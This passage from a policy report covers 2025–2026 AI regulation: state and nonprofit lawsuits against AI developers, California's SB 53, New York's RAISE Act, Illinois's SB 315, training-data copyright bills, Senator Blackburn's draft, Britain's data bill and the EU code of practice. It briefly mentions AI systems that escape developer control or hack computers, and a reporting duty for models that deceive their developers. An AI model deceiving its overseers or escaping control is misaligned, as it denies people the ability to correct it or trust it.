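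Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, and Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) noted that seven of them had Republican attorneys general. These lawsuits also combined claims about harm to children with claims about rogue AI agents. Idaho's lawsuit cited "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states want financial penalties and a court order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values.

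On November 12, four nonprofits went further and sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs were the consumer group Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. They asked the court to halt development of the most advanced models (Tuoi Tre News, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development*, 2026).

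The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people challenge unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they object to: building AI that improves itself, building artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance.

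Private plaintiffs can't collect damages under this law, and they must show that they lost money or property. California's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet this test by spending staff time to counter a practice, which may help the nonprofits. The claim about hacking looks stronger than the one about superintelligence, because hacking is already illegal and building superintelligence is not. The complaint quotes executives' warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly". The quotes help show that the companies knew about the danger, but citing them may lead executives to say less about it. No court had ruled on the case by mid-November. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit that accuses several of the same companies of illegally agreeing to slow down.

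Harm to individuals has clearly brought safety advocates new allies, including Republican attorneys general who might never have sued over the risk of extinction alone. It is less clear whether those allies will win protection against a catastrophe. Parental controls and age checks may save a teenager's life, but they do nothing to stop a terrorist or an escaped AI agent. Better testing and monitoring could help prevent both kinds of harm, if a court or a settlement required them.

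The state lawsuits will probably be the first real test. In August 2026, Meta settled similar claims from nearly every state for $18 billion and promised stronger protections for children. OpenAI could offer to improve its existing version of ChatGPT for teenagers as part of a similar deal. If it also offered enough money, the states might drop their demand about self-improving models, which would be much harder to define and enforce.

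## The state laws that passed after SB 1047

Less than two years after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California, New York and Illinois had enacted safety rules for frontier models. The three laws share much of their text and rely mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and tell the state about serious incidents. None of the laws includes SB 1047's ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model.

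The table compares the final versions. The California and New York entries are based on the texts of the laws, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The Illinois entries are based mostly on two law-firm summaries, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

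| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53, California (2025) | RAISE Act, New York (as amended in 2026) | SB 315, Illinois (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | More than 10^26 operations; heaviest duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Closely follows SB 53 |
| Published safety plan | Yes, plus a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes, from 2028 |
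| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including any theft of model weights | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; theft counts only if it leads to death or injury | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger; same definition of an incident as SB 53 | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Protects employees who handle the risk of critical incidents | No new protection | Stronger internal reporting duties than in the other two states |
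| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent, but only after harm or in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Liability | Courts would weigh the quality of the developer's plan | No new liability for harm; only the attorney general can seek penalties | No private lawsuits over violations | Only the attorney general can enforce the law |

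The new penalties are small for the companies that face them. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any developer above the $500 million threshold. Because the heaviest duties apply only above that threshold, a startup that has raised billions of dollars but sells very little escapes them.

### California: a panel of experts and a narrower bill

After the veto, Newsom asked three people to lead a working group on frontier models. They were Fei-Fei Li, who had warned that SB 1047 would hurt academic research; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would report incidents and disclose how they manage risks, and outsiders would check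 their claims.

Wiener introduced SB 53 before the report came out. The Senate passed it 37–0 in May, when it dealt mostly with CalCompute and whistleblowers. In July, Wiener added requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents, in line with the working group's advice.

Both sides then cited the governor's report. The Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, called it the foundation for the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies quoted the report's warning against thresholds based on a company's size. The dispute was narrower than the one over SB 1047 because both sides accepted the report as a standard and disagreed about how well the bill met it.

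At first the bill got stricter. On July 16, according to staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Wiener agreed to require annual outside audits and to lower the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. The staff argued that companies should not assess themselves, just as a teacher would not let students grade their own exams. But there were few qualified auditors, so the audits would not have started until 2030. Wiener also exempted developers with revenue below $100 million, a figure Anthropic had suggested nine days earlier.

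In September, late amendments weakened the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The amendments removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. Developers no longer had to report stolen model weights unless the theft led to death or injury. They could send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they used internally, instead of publishing their assessments. The attorney general lost the power to update the definition of a covered developer, and the state's technology department can now only recommend changes. The bill also overrode rules that cities and counties had adopted since the start of 2025 on catastrophic risk from frontier developers.

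The committee also recorded a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, but the limit for minor mistakes rose a hundredfold. Under the July text, the $10 million maximum applied only to a repeated, knowing violation that created a serious danger. A company that unknowingly published a report late would have faced at most $10,000, and could have avoided a first penalty by fixing the problem within 30 days. The final law has a single limit of $1 million and no grace period, though the amount must still depend on the severity of the violation. Trade associations complained about a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error".

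The final law dropped whistleblower protection for contractors, including the outside experts companies hire to test their models. The July text also covered all employees, but the final law covers only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law if they report a violation, but they may have no protection if they report a danger that breaks no law.

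The best evidence about who wanted these changes is a July letter from the Chamber of Commerce and its allies. They asked legislators to stop counting contractors as employees, exclude risks that come from publicly available information, and let companies use their existing model cards as transparency reports. The final bill did all of this. It went further than the letter on contractors, whom the letter had suggested protecting under a different label. The letter was about a version of the bill that had already dropped audits, so it doesn't show who wanted them removed. San Francisco Public Press (2026) asked Wiener for records of contacts with the industry but got no response, and legislative officials declined to release them.

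### How the line-up changed

Anthropic and the California Federation of Labor Unions joined the list of SB 53's supporters between the July and September hearings. Anthropic's letter described the confidential summaries that the late amendments had introduced, so the company was endorsing the weaker text. The bill also allowed 15 days to report most incidents, protected only direct employees and left out the checks on cloud customers, all of which legislators had refused Anthropic in 2024. Anthropic had reported spending $200,000 on lobbying over SB 53, according to San Francisco Public Press.

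Anthropic's support was valuable because the company would have to obey the law. Opponents could hardly say that compliance was impossible when a leading developer said it already did most of what the bill required. Anthropic also warned that without such a law, competition might lead developers to cut back their safety programs.

The sponsors kept supporting the bill even though it no longer required audits. Sabatier's framework would predict this for Encode and the Secure AI Project, which cared more about catastrophic risk than about any single clause. Economic Security California Action still had CalCompute, although the law did not fund it.

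Only four groups limited their position to "oppose unless amended": the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Insights Association, which represents market researchers. In 2024 the California Chamber had insisted that no amount of fine-tuning could repair SB 1047. This time it thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements", although it still wanted changes. The Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Business Software Association, the Consumer Technology Association and the Los Angeles County Business Federation didn't soften and opposed the bill outright.

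The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59–7, and the Senate accepted the amendments 29–8, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly one year after vetoing SB 1047. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), promoted the law as a way to encourage innovation as well as protect the public.

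### New York: a law rewritten after it passed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored it, and the AI industry later tried to keep Bores out of Congress. The bill banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and required companies to report any theft of a model's weights. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

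RAISE now contains no requirement for outside audits and no protections for whistleblowers. Staff of the California committee included both in their description of it, but they were citing an earlier draft than the one New York's legislature passed.

Of the 79 letters that legislators received about the bill, 73 were in favor, San Francisco Public Press reported. Supporters included safety groups, startups and even some venture capital firms. In December, ParentsTogether and the Tech Oversight Project (2025) organized a letter in which more than 150 parents urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the bill.

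NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress asked for a veto of New York's RAISE Act. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, was particularly active against the bill, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. The AI Alliance also paid for advertisements against it. The advertisements cost $17,000 to $25,000, according to *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025).

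A New York governor can wait until the end of the year to act on a bill and use the time to negotiate a "chapter amendment", a second bill that changes the first after the governor has signed it. Hochul's proposal replaced the text of RAISE with language nearly identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Gounardes later confirmed that the governor's office had insisted on California's approach.

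Hochul's reasons are less clear. In her signing memo, she complained that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Gounardes described heavy pressure from venture capitalists during the negotiations. But Hochul's proposal went further than the local trade group Tech:NYC had asked, according to sources in Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, and Tech:NYC preferred some of the original wording. Hochul was also raising money for reelection from both sides. Bores co-hosted an event with AI experts that raised nearly $250,000, and the investor Ron Conway, who had lobbied against SB 1047, helped with fundraising in San Francisco. None of this shows that donors dictated the text.

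Hochul signed RAISE on December 19, 2025, after the sponsors had agreed to amend it. The Senate passed the amendment 58–1 in January, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, and Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026. If legislators had let the amendment fail, the original law would have taken effect, but they would have broken a deal with a governor whose signature they needed for other bills. Gounardes said he was "happy where we ended" but hoped to strengthen the law later.

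The amendment removed the ban on dangerous releases and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent. It also replaced a test based on computing power with California's revenue threshold for the heaviest duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The most serious loss may have been the early warnings. The original bill would have required a company to tell the state about stolen weights before anyone could use them to make a weapon, but now the company can wait until someone gets hurt. The main exception is that a company must report a model that deceives its developer in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe, even if nobody has been harmed.

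New York's law created a regulator that California lacks, an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and is funded by fees on developers. San Francisco Public Press called the two states' laws nearly indistinguishable in their regulatory effect, which is fair as far as the definition of an incident goes. Large developers must file a statement identifying their main owners before they can operate a frontier model in New York. In California, Wiener had given up a dedicated regulator in 2024 and the attorney general's power to update SB 53's scope in 2025. New York's office could make the law more demanding without another vote, although it could also do very little.

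The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### Illinois: the audits return

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52–5 in May 2026 (*Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements*, 2026), and the House approved it 110–0 (Tech Jack Solutions, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. Most of it takes effect in January 2027, but the requirements for safety plans and audits start a year later (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

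The Illinois law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, quoted by Anintent, argued that currently "the AI companies grade their own homework". California had also planned to require audits but dropped them, and Illinois's will start two years earlier than California's would have. The auditors will check whether a company complies with the law, which is useful, but a company can fully follow a safety plan that is itself weak.

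OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the bill, although OpenAI had opposed SB 53 less than a year before. One likely reason is that a third law with similar definitions added relatively little work apart from the audits, since developers already had to follow SB 53 and would soon have to follow RAISE. Illinois legislators estimated that the three states made up about 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so matching laws could serve as a partial national standard. SB 315 also stops cities and counties from regulating AI themselves, which protects companies from another set of rules.

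Lawyers disagreed about whether the states were converging. Davis Wright Tremaine described a "common state-level regulatory model", while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) described an "emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are reasonable, since the laws' definitions mostly match but their deadlines, regulators and audit rules differ.

### Why these bills succeeded

Any explanation of why the later bills became law has to focus on Governors Newsom and Hochul, who were harder to persuade than the legislators. California's legislature had also passed SB 1047. SB 53 did much better than SB 1047 in the Assembly, but it got one vote fewer on final passage in the Senate. New York's legislature passed RAISE while the bill still banned dangerous releases.

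Weaker duties probably helped these laws pass. The clearest evidence is from New York, because the sponsors and the legislature stayed the same while the text changed, and Hochul signed only after she got the changes. But she might have signed a stronger bill if the sponsors had held out, since people close to the negotiations thought an outright veto was unlikely. A stricter law can also pass easily, as one did in Illinois, at least when companies already follow most of its rules elsewhere.

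The wider alliance is a less convincing explanation. SEIU California supported both SB 1047 and SB 53, and ParentsTogether or its political arm backed SB 1047, SB 53 and RAISE, so their support can't by itself explain why SB 1047 failed and the other two became law. Anthropic's endorsement was the more important change in California, but it came after the amendments. It may have persuaded Newsom to sign, or it may have been another result of weakening the bill.

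The working group answered Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 lacked evidence, and made it politically easier for him to sign a bill that followed his own experts' advice. It seems to have had less influence on what the law required. The final version dropped the outside checks that the experts had recommended and raised a threshold of the kind they had warned against.

National politics had also changed. President Trump wanted to stop states from regulating AI, and Democratic governors could present their laws as a response to Washington's failure to act. When Pritzker signed SB 315, he accused many in Washington of being "captive to special interests", according to the Daily Herald. But opposition to Trump didn't always make a governor want stronger rules. Hochul was cutting back RAISE in the same weeks that Trump was preparing an executive order against state AI laws.

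These cases can't show how much each cause mattered. Between SB 1047 and SB 53, the text, the expert advice, the supporters and the national debate all changed within a year, and some of the changes caused others. The later laws aren't independent tests, because New York and Illinois copied much of California's text. Separating the effect of allies from the effect of weaker duties would require a state where a leading developer supported a bill as strict as SB 1047, or where every developer opposed one as mild as SB 53. Illinois comes closest to the first case, but its SB 315 doesn't ban dangerous releases, the part of SB 1047 that would have restricted developers most.

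## Copyright holders and training data

SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, but not to disclose which books, songs or films they trained their models on. Copyright holders care mostly about the training data. They have famous members, experienced lobbyists and a grievance that voters easily understand, so safety advocates have good reason to want them as allies. The two groups have occasionally backed the same bill. In Britain, though, a fight over copyright was one of the reasons a promised AI safety bill didn't appear.

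### What each side would learn from disclosure

Copyright holders who want AI companies to ask permission and pay for their work differ on the terms they would accept. A record label with a large catalog may want to sell licenses, while an illustrator may want to refuse at any price. But both first have to find out whether a company used their work, which gives them a shared reason to demand disclosure of training data.

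Artists have difficulty finding out whether an AI developer copied their work. The law allows two artists to make nearly identical pictures as long as neither copied the other, so an artist who recognizes their work in an AI system's output still has to prove copying. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), this takes either direct evidence or both proof that the developer had access to the picture and substantial evidence of copying. A little-known artist can get such evidence only through an expensive lawsuit.

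Safety researchers also want to know about training data, but at a different level of detail. Someone worried about biological weapons would ask whether a developer removed papers on making viruses more dangerous and how many got past the filter, while a novelist would ask whether the data included a particular novel. A general summary of the datasets helps both a little, but a tool for looking up individual works helps only the novelist. Most of what safety rules require, such as incident reports and test results, is useless in a copyright case.

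Disclosures about safety and about training data also have to reach different people. A government office can read safety documents in confidence, as California's does with summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. A novelist who wants to sue or negotiate needs to see the training data information personally, which is harder to reconcile with a company's trade secrets. Legislators who put both kinds of disclosure in one bill could therefore give the safety part a trade secret problem that it wouldn't have had on its own.

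Requiring developers to get permission and pay for training data has even less to do with safety. A developer that paid for every book could still build a model that helped a terrorist, while a harmless poetry generator might infringe thousands of copyrights. Licensing would make training more expensive, which might slow AI development a little, but the cost wouldn't depend on how dangerous a model was.

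### Where American courts stand

Whether AI companies need permission to train on copyrighted work depends on fair use, an exception in American copyright law. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies, but neither gave the industry general permission to train on copyrighted work. In the case against Anthropic, the judge found that training on books was fair use because the model turned them into something different. The judge also found that Anthropic could legally scan books it had bought but not download pirated copies, of which it had downloaded more than seven million. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, promising authors around $3,000 each.

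The judge in the case against Meta, Vince Chhabria, also found fair use, but only because the authors had presented no meaningful evidence that Meta's model hurt the market for their books. He wrote that plaintiffs with better evidence would "often win".

A third case concerned Ross Intelligence, a startup that trained a legal search tool on summaries from its competitor Westlaw. A federal judge in Delaware rejected Ross's fair use defense in 2025. The Third Circuit appeals court also rejected it on September 29, 2026, The Rio Times reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). But the court distinguished Ross's tool from generative AI, so the ruling doesn't settle the law for chatbots.

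By June 2026, AI companies faced more than 100 copyright lawsuits in the United States, most of them about training data, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026). *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reported that in September the Justice Department sided with OpenAI in one of them.

This uncertainty makes it hard to legislate. Developers have little reason to accept a licensing law if the courts may decide they owe nothing, and copyright holders who may win in court have little reason to accept a weak one.

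### California's AB 2013 and AB 412

Newsom signed AB 2013 on September 28, 2024, the day before vetoing SB 1047. Since January 2026, the law has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including whether these contain copyrighted material. An author can learn that a company trained on copyrighted books, but not which ones. Musk's company xAI sued the state in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to give away trade secrets.

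AB 412, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly privacy committee, would have let copyright owners ask AI developers whether particular works were in their training data. Under the June 2026 version, the owner of a work registered with the US Copyright Office could have submitted its registration number through a developer's website. The developer would have had 30 days to search its training data, including for cropped, resized or excerpted copies, and list any of the owner's works it found. Owners could have made one request per model every three months, covering any number of works.

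The bill exempted models trained only on public datasets, works the developer owned, or works the developer had licensed for training. It also exempted models that universities and governments built and used only for noncommercial research.

An owner who got no answer could have sued for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater, and each day of delay counted as a new violation. A developer that was 60 days late would have owed $60,000 to one owner, or $60 million if it had ignored 1,000 owners. Bauer-Kahan agreed in June to make owners give 30 days' notice before suing, so a developer could have avoided paying by answering. But AB 412 could have cost a careless company much more than SB 53, which has a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

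SAG-AFTRA, which had also supported SB 1047, sponsored the bill with the Concept Art Association and the National Association of Voice Actors. Its supporters included the Writers Guild of America West, the Graphic Artists Guild, the California Democratic Party and more than 23,000 individuals. The Senate Judiciary Committee's list of supporters does not include the Recording Industry Association of America, the Motion Picture Association or the Authors Guild. Large labels and studios can afford to sue, so they had less need for a cheap way to find out what a company had trained on. Some also expect to do business with AI companies. Or they may have preferred to wait for a federal law.

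AB 412's list of supporters looks very different from SB 53's. None of SB 53's sponsors (Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action) is on it, although the California Federation of Labor Unions backed both bills. The opponents overlap much more. All nine groups that had opposed SB 53 or asked for changes to it also opposed AB 412. The same trade associations therefore faced two sets of supporters who did little to help each other.

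The supporters had a reason to keep their bills separate. Adding AB 412's copyright rules to SB 53 would have given groups that defend the public's access to information cause to oppose a safety bill. Four such groups opposed AB 412: Creative Commons, Public Knowledge, Library Futures and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). EFF had been willing to support SB 1047 with amendments, but it warned that AB 412 would entrench large companies, because only they could afford to try to comply.

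The Business Software Alliance (2026) complained that developers would often find the requests "impossible to satisfy". The business coalition against AB 412 argued that AB 2013 had made the bill unnecessary, and that people could claim to own a copyrighted work as soon as they posted a comment on a web page. The objection about comments was mostly wrong, since AB 412 covered only works that were registered, preregistered or indexed with the Copyright Office, apart from some old sound recordings. Smaller developers had a better case because the bill had no revenue or computing threshold, and a startup would have needed much the same search system as Google.

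AB 412 also faced a legal problem that SB 53 did not. Federal copyright law overrides state laws that create equivalent rights. *Hollywood's AI copyright frustrations boil over* (Katzenberger, Mui and Ventura, 2025) reported that the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson predicted at a December 2025 hearing that courts would probably strike the bill down. Bauer-Kahan disagreed and expected companies to sue over any bill she wrote. Committee staff thought that AB 412 would probably survive the main test, because it neither banned training on copyrighted works nor required payment. They were less sure whether a court would find that it obstructed the general purposes of federal law.

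Copyright holders and safety advocates have different interests in Washington, because states can write their own safety rules for frontier models unless Congress stops them, but they can't change copyright law. Copyright holders therefore lose less than safety advocates if Congress overrides state AI laws, and they may accept an override in exchange for a federal licensing rule. Performers have more to lose, because some states protect people's voices and faces. Musicians helped defeat a federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025.

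The Assembly passed AB 412 by 45–16 in May 2025, and two Senate committees approved it by 6–2 and 12–0 in June 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*. The Senate Appropriations Committee then put it on the suspense file, a list of bills the committee decides on together later. The committee held it there on August 13, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2026). That ended the bill's chances for the session without a vote of the full Senate.

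### Senator Blackburn's draft

In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee tried to satisfy copyright holders, parents, safety advocates and President Trump with one bill. Her discussion draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, nearly 300 pages long, was meant to create the single national rulebook Trump had requested. *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Blackburn, 2026) summarized the bill's copyright clause, under which training on copyrighted works without permission would not be fair use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had defended the opposite position in court for years.

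The draft also contained a strong safety rule. It would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in an evaluation program at the Department of Energy, according to Fox Rothschild's *Trump America AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026). The department could have asked for a model's code, weights and training data, and a company that refused could not have deployed the model. None of the state laws in California, New York and Illinois gives a government that power.

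Officials could therefore have examined training data for danger, and copyright owners could have subpoenaed records about it after swearing that they believed in good faith that the developer had used their work. The subpoena provision came from the TRAIN Act, a separate bill that SAG-AFTRA, the Recording Academy and the Authors Guild endorsed. Giella noted that the TRAIN Act had Democratic and Republican sponsors in both chambers.

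Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (April 2026) lists the bill's supporters. They include the Recording Industry Association of America, the Motion Picture Association, the Authors Guild, and associations of music and news publishers, as well as Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI. This is the clearest public example of large copyright holders supporting a bill with a frontier safety rule. The Recording Industry Association and the Authors Guild were not on the committee lists for SB 1047 or SB 53. SAG-AFTRA backed SB 1047, but it represents performers, not companies that own catalogs.

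Their statements suggest that they had little else in common. None of the ten copyright and creators' groups mentioned the evaluation of advanced models, and none of the four AI safety groups mentioned copyright. Some of the support was also weaker than the list implied. The Motion Picture Association said only that it appreciated Blackburn's commitment and looked forward to working with her. The Recording Industry Association wrongly claimed that courts had made clear that training requires a license.

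An alliance like this can hold together as long as each member gets its own clause. But each clause also had opponents.

| Part of the draft | Who mainly wanted it | Who objected |
|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed training is not fair use | Labels, authors and publishers | AI developers; the White House, which wanted courts to decide |
| Subpoenas for training records | Authors and performers | Critics who feared abuse and the loss of trade secrets |
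| Mandatory evaluation of the largest models | AI safety groups | Supporters of voluntary testing |
| Product liability for AI developers | Parents and child-safety groups | Developers; the White House disagreed with the draft's approach |
| Repeal of Section 230, which protects websites from lawsuits over users' posts | Some child-safety groups | Online platforms; the White House also disagreed |
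| Federal override of some state AI laws | AI companies and some conservatives | Groups that wanted states to stay free to regulate |

Two days after Blackburn released the draft, the White House published its own recommendations. The Trump administration believed that training on copyrighted works was legal but asked Congress to leave the question to the courts. Blackburn's bill, though named after the president, therefore contradicted his administration on the clause that mattered most to record labels. The administration was more open to letting copyright holders negotiate with AI companies as a group without breaking antitrust law.

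The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, published the most detailed attack, *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026). It objected to the copyright clause, the subpoenas and the mandatory evaluation for separate reasons, but called the whole bill "simply a non-starter". It warned that a rule against any AI output that "derives from" copyrighted works would make virtually every major model illegal. The draft bill didn't define "derives from", so that reading is possible. But the draft also had a section on "derivative works", and courts, which already know how to identify those, might have read the phrase more narrowly.

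On evaluation, the think tank feared that foreign spies would steal model weights from the government, and pointed out that the Department of Energy had suffered 159 successful cyber intrusions between 2010 and 2014. This is a serious concern, since stolen weights could end up with the people the safety rule was meant to stop. Congress could have reduced the risk by letting officials test a model on the developer's own computers. The copyright dispute had no such technical fix, because the two sides disagreed about who should pay whom.

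By June, Blackburn was negotiating a smaller package with the White House. According to her spokesperson in Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026), it would have combined an override of some state AI laws with the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which would let people control digital copies of their voices and faces. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that the override would last three years. The spokesperson did not list the fair-use clause or the mandatory evaluations as part of the package.

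Even the smaller package made child-safety groups uncomfortable because it would override state laws, and White House officials disagreed about how far the override should go, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026).

In July the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced the NO FAKES Act as a separate bill (Siler, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*). Performers now had a chance of getting one of their main demands without the rest of Blackburn's draft. A popular clause can help a large bill pass, but Congress can also pass that clause separately, and no comparable group of senators was ready to back the evaluation program. In late November, Giella still described Blackburn's bill as a discussion draft and expected the next Congress to take up copyright.

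### Britain's data bill and the missing AI bill

After winning the 2024 election, Britain's Labour government promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful AI models. It planned a short bill on safety, separate from its plans for copyright.

That December, the government proposed to let AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owner opted out. Lewis Silkin's *Unfinished works* (2026) explains that this would have brought British law broadly into line with the European Union's. The creative industries strongly opposed it, partly because there was no agreed technical way to opt out. An author might also never learn that a company had ignored their opt-out.

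Baroness Beeban Kidron, a film director and campaigner for children's safety online, led the opposition in the House of Lords. Her allies had no copyright bill to amend, so they used the Data (Use and Access) Bill, a government bill on other subjects. The Lords' amendments would have made AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had trained on, and let the UK's data-protection regulator enforce this, according to BCLP's *Getting the balance right*. Well-known entertainers supported the amendments.

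The House of Commons kept rejecting the Lords' amendments, and the bill went back and forth between the two chambers for five weeks. The Lords gave way on June 11, 2025. Hogan Lovells' *UK Data Use and Access Bill copyright clauses finally agreed* (2025) reported that the final bill gave the government nine months to publish an assessment of the economic effects. The government also had to publish a report on the use of copyrighted works in AI development, but the bill didn't require AI companies to disclose their training data.

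But the fight also changed the government's plans for AI. To calm the critics, ministers had promised to deal with copyright in a separate bill. Technology Secretary Peter Kyle then favored including copyright in a "comprehensive" AI bill in the next session of Parliament, which could mean a delay of a year or more, according to PYMNTS. The safety rules planned for a short bill would have to wait for a law that also settled a dispute between AI companies and the creative industries.

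Copyright was only one cause of the delay. In February 2025, months before the fight in the Lords peaked, The Guardian reported that ministers were holding back the safety bill to avoid diverging from the Trump administration. The government may have found a comprehensive bill convenient because it could put off both arguments. Still, combining copyright and safety in one bill made the safety rules harder to pass, since even a member of Parliament who supported them might now vote against the bill over copyright.

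In March 2026 the government put off copyright reform too, and no comprehensive AI bill had appeared by then. The creative industries hadn't won disclosure, but they had stopped the opt-out plan for the time being. They had never campaigned against the safety rules. Safety advocates lost time because the government attached their bill to the copyright dispute, and they had few ways to object.

### Europe's separate chapters

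The European Union's AI Act already covered both copyright and safety. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the Act. Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, with separate authors for each of its three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all these developers, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few whose models pose systemic risk.

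Under the copyright chapter, a company commits to respect paywalls and machine-readable instructions not to crawl a site, to take steps against outputs that infringe copyright, and to give copyright holders a way to complain. The safety chapter details the act's duties on testing, security and incident reports. A company can meet the commitments in one chapter while breaking those in the other.

Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to prove another way that they obey the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signers could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported that 26 companies had signed by early August. They included Amazon, Anthropic,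 Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

xAI signed only the safety chapter. The company said that it supported AI safety, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, but it considered the copyright provisions an overreach. Five months later it sued California over AB 2013, so its objection to rules about training data seems to have been consistent. The AI Act's duties on transparency and copyright still apply to xAI, which has to show in its own way that it meets them.

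Meta did not sign any part of the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta is still bound by the act.

Copyright holders were unhappy as well. In a joint statement on July 30, 2025, organizations representing European authors, performers, publishers and producers called the code and the Commission's related measures a missed opportunity. They had expected the act to give them practical ways to enforce their rights, and felt the Commission had listened mainly to AI companies.

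The separate chapters probably preserved an important safety commitment from xAI. If the code had been a single document, xAI would have had to accept copyright terms it disliked or refuse the safety terms too. It might have accepted everything, as OpenAI and Google did, but its later lawsuit makes that less likely. Meta could also have signed only the safety chapter and refused, so separate chapters only help when a company objects to one subject and not the other.

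This arrangement puts copyright holders at a disadvantage. A company that wants credit for taking safety seriously can sign the safety chapter without conceding anything on copyright, so copyright holders can't use its interest in safety to get concessions.

The Commission could separate the subjects because the AI Act had already passed and its duties bound every developer, including those that signed nothing. Blackburn was still looking for votes, and without the fair-use clause, the record labels would have had little reason to support a bill to send AI models to the Department of Energy for testing.

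## Labor unions

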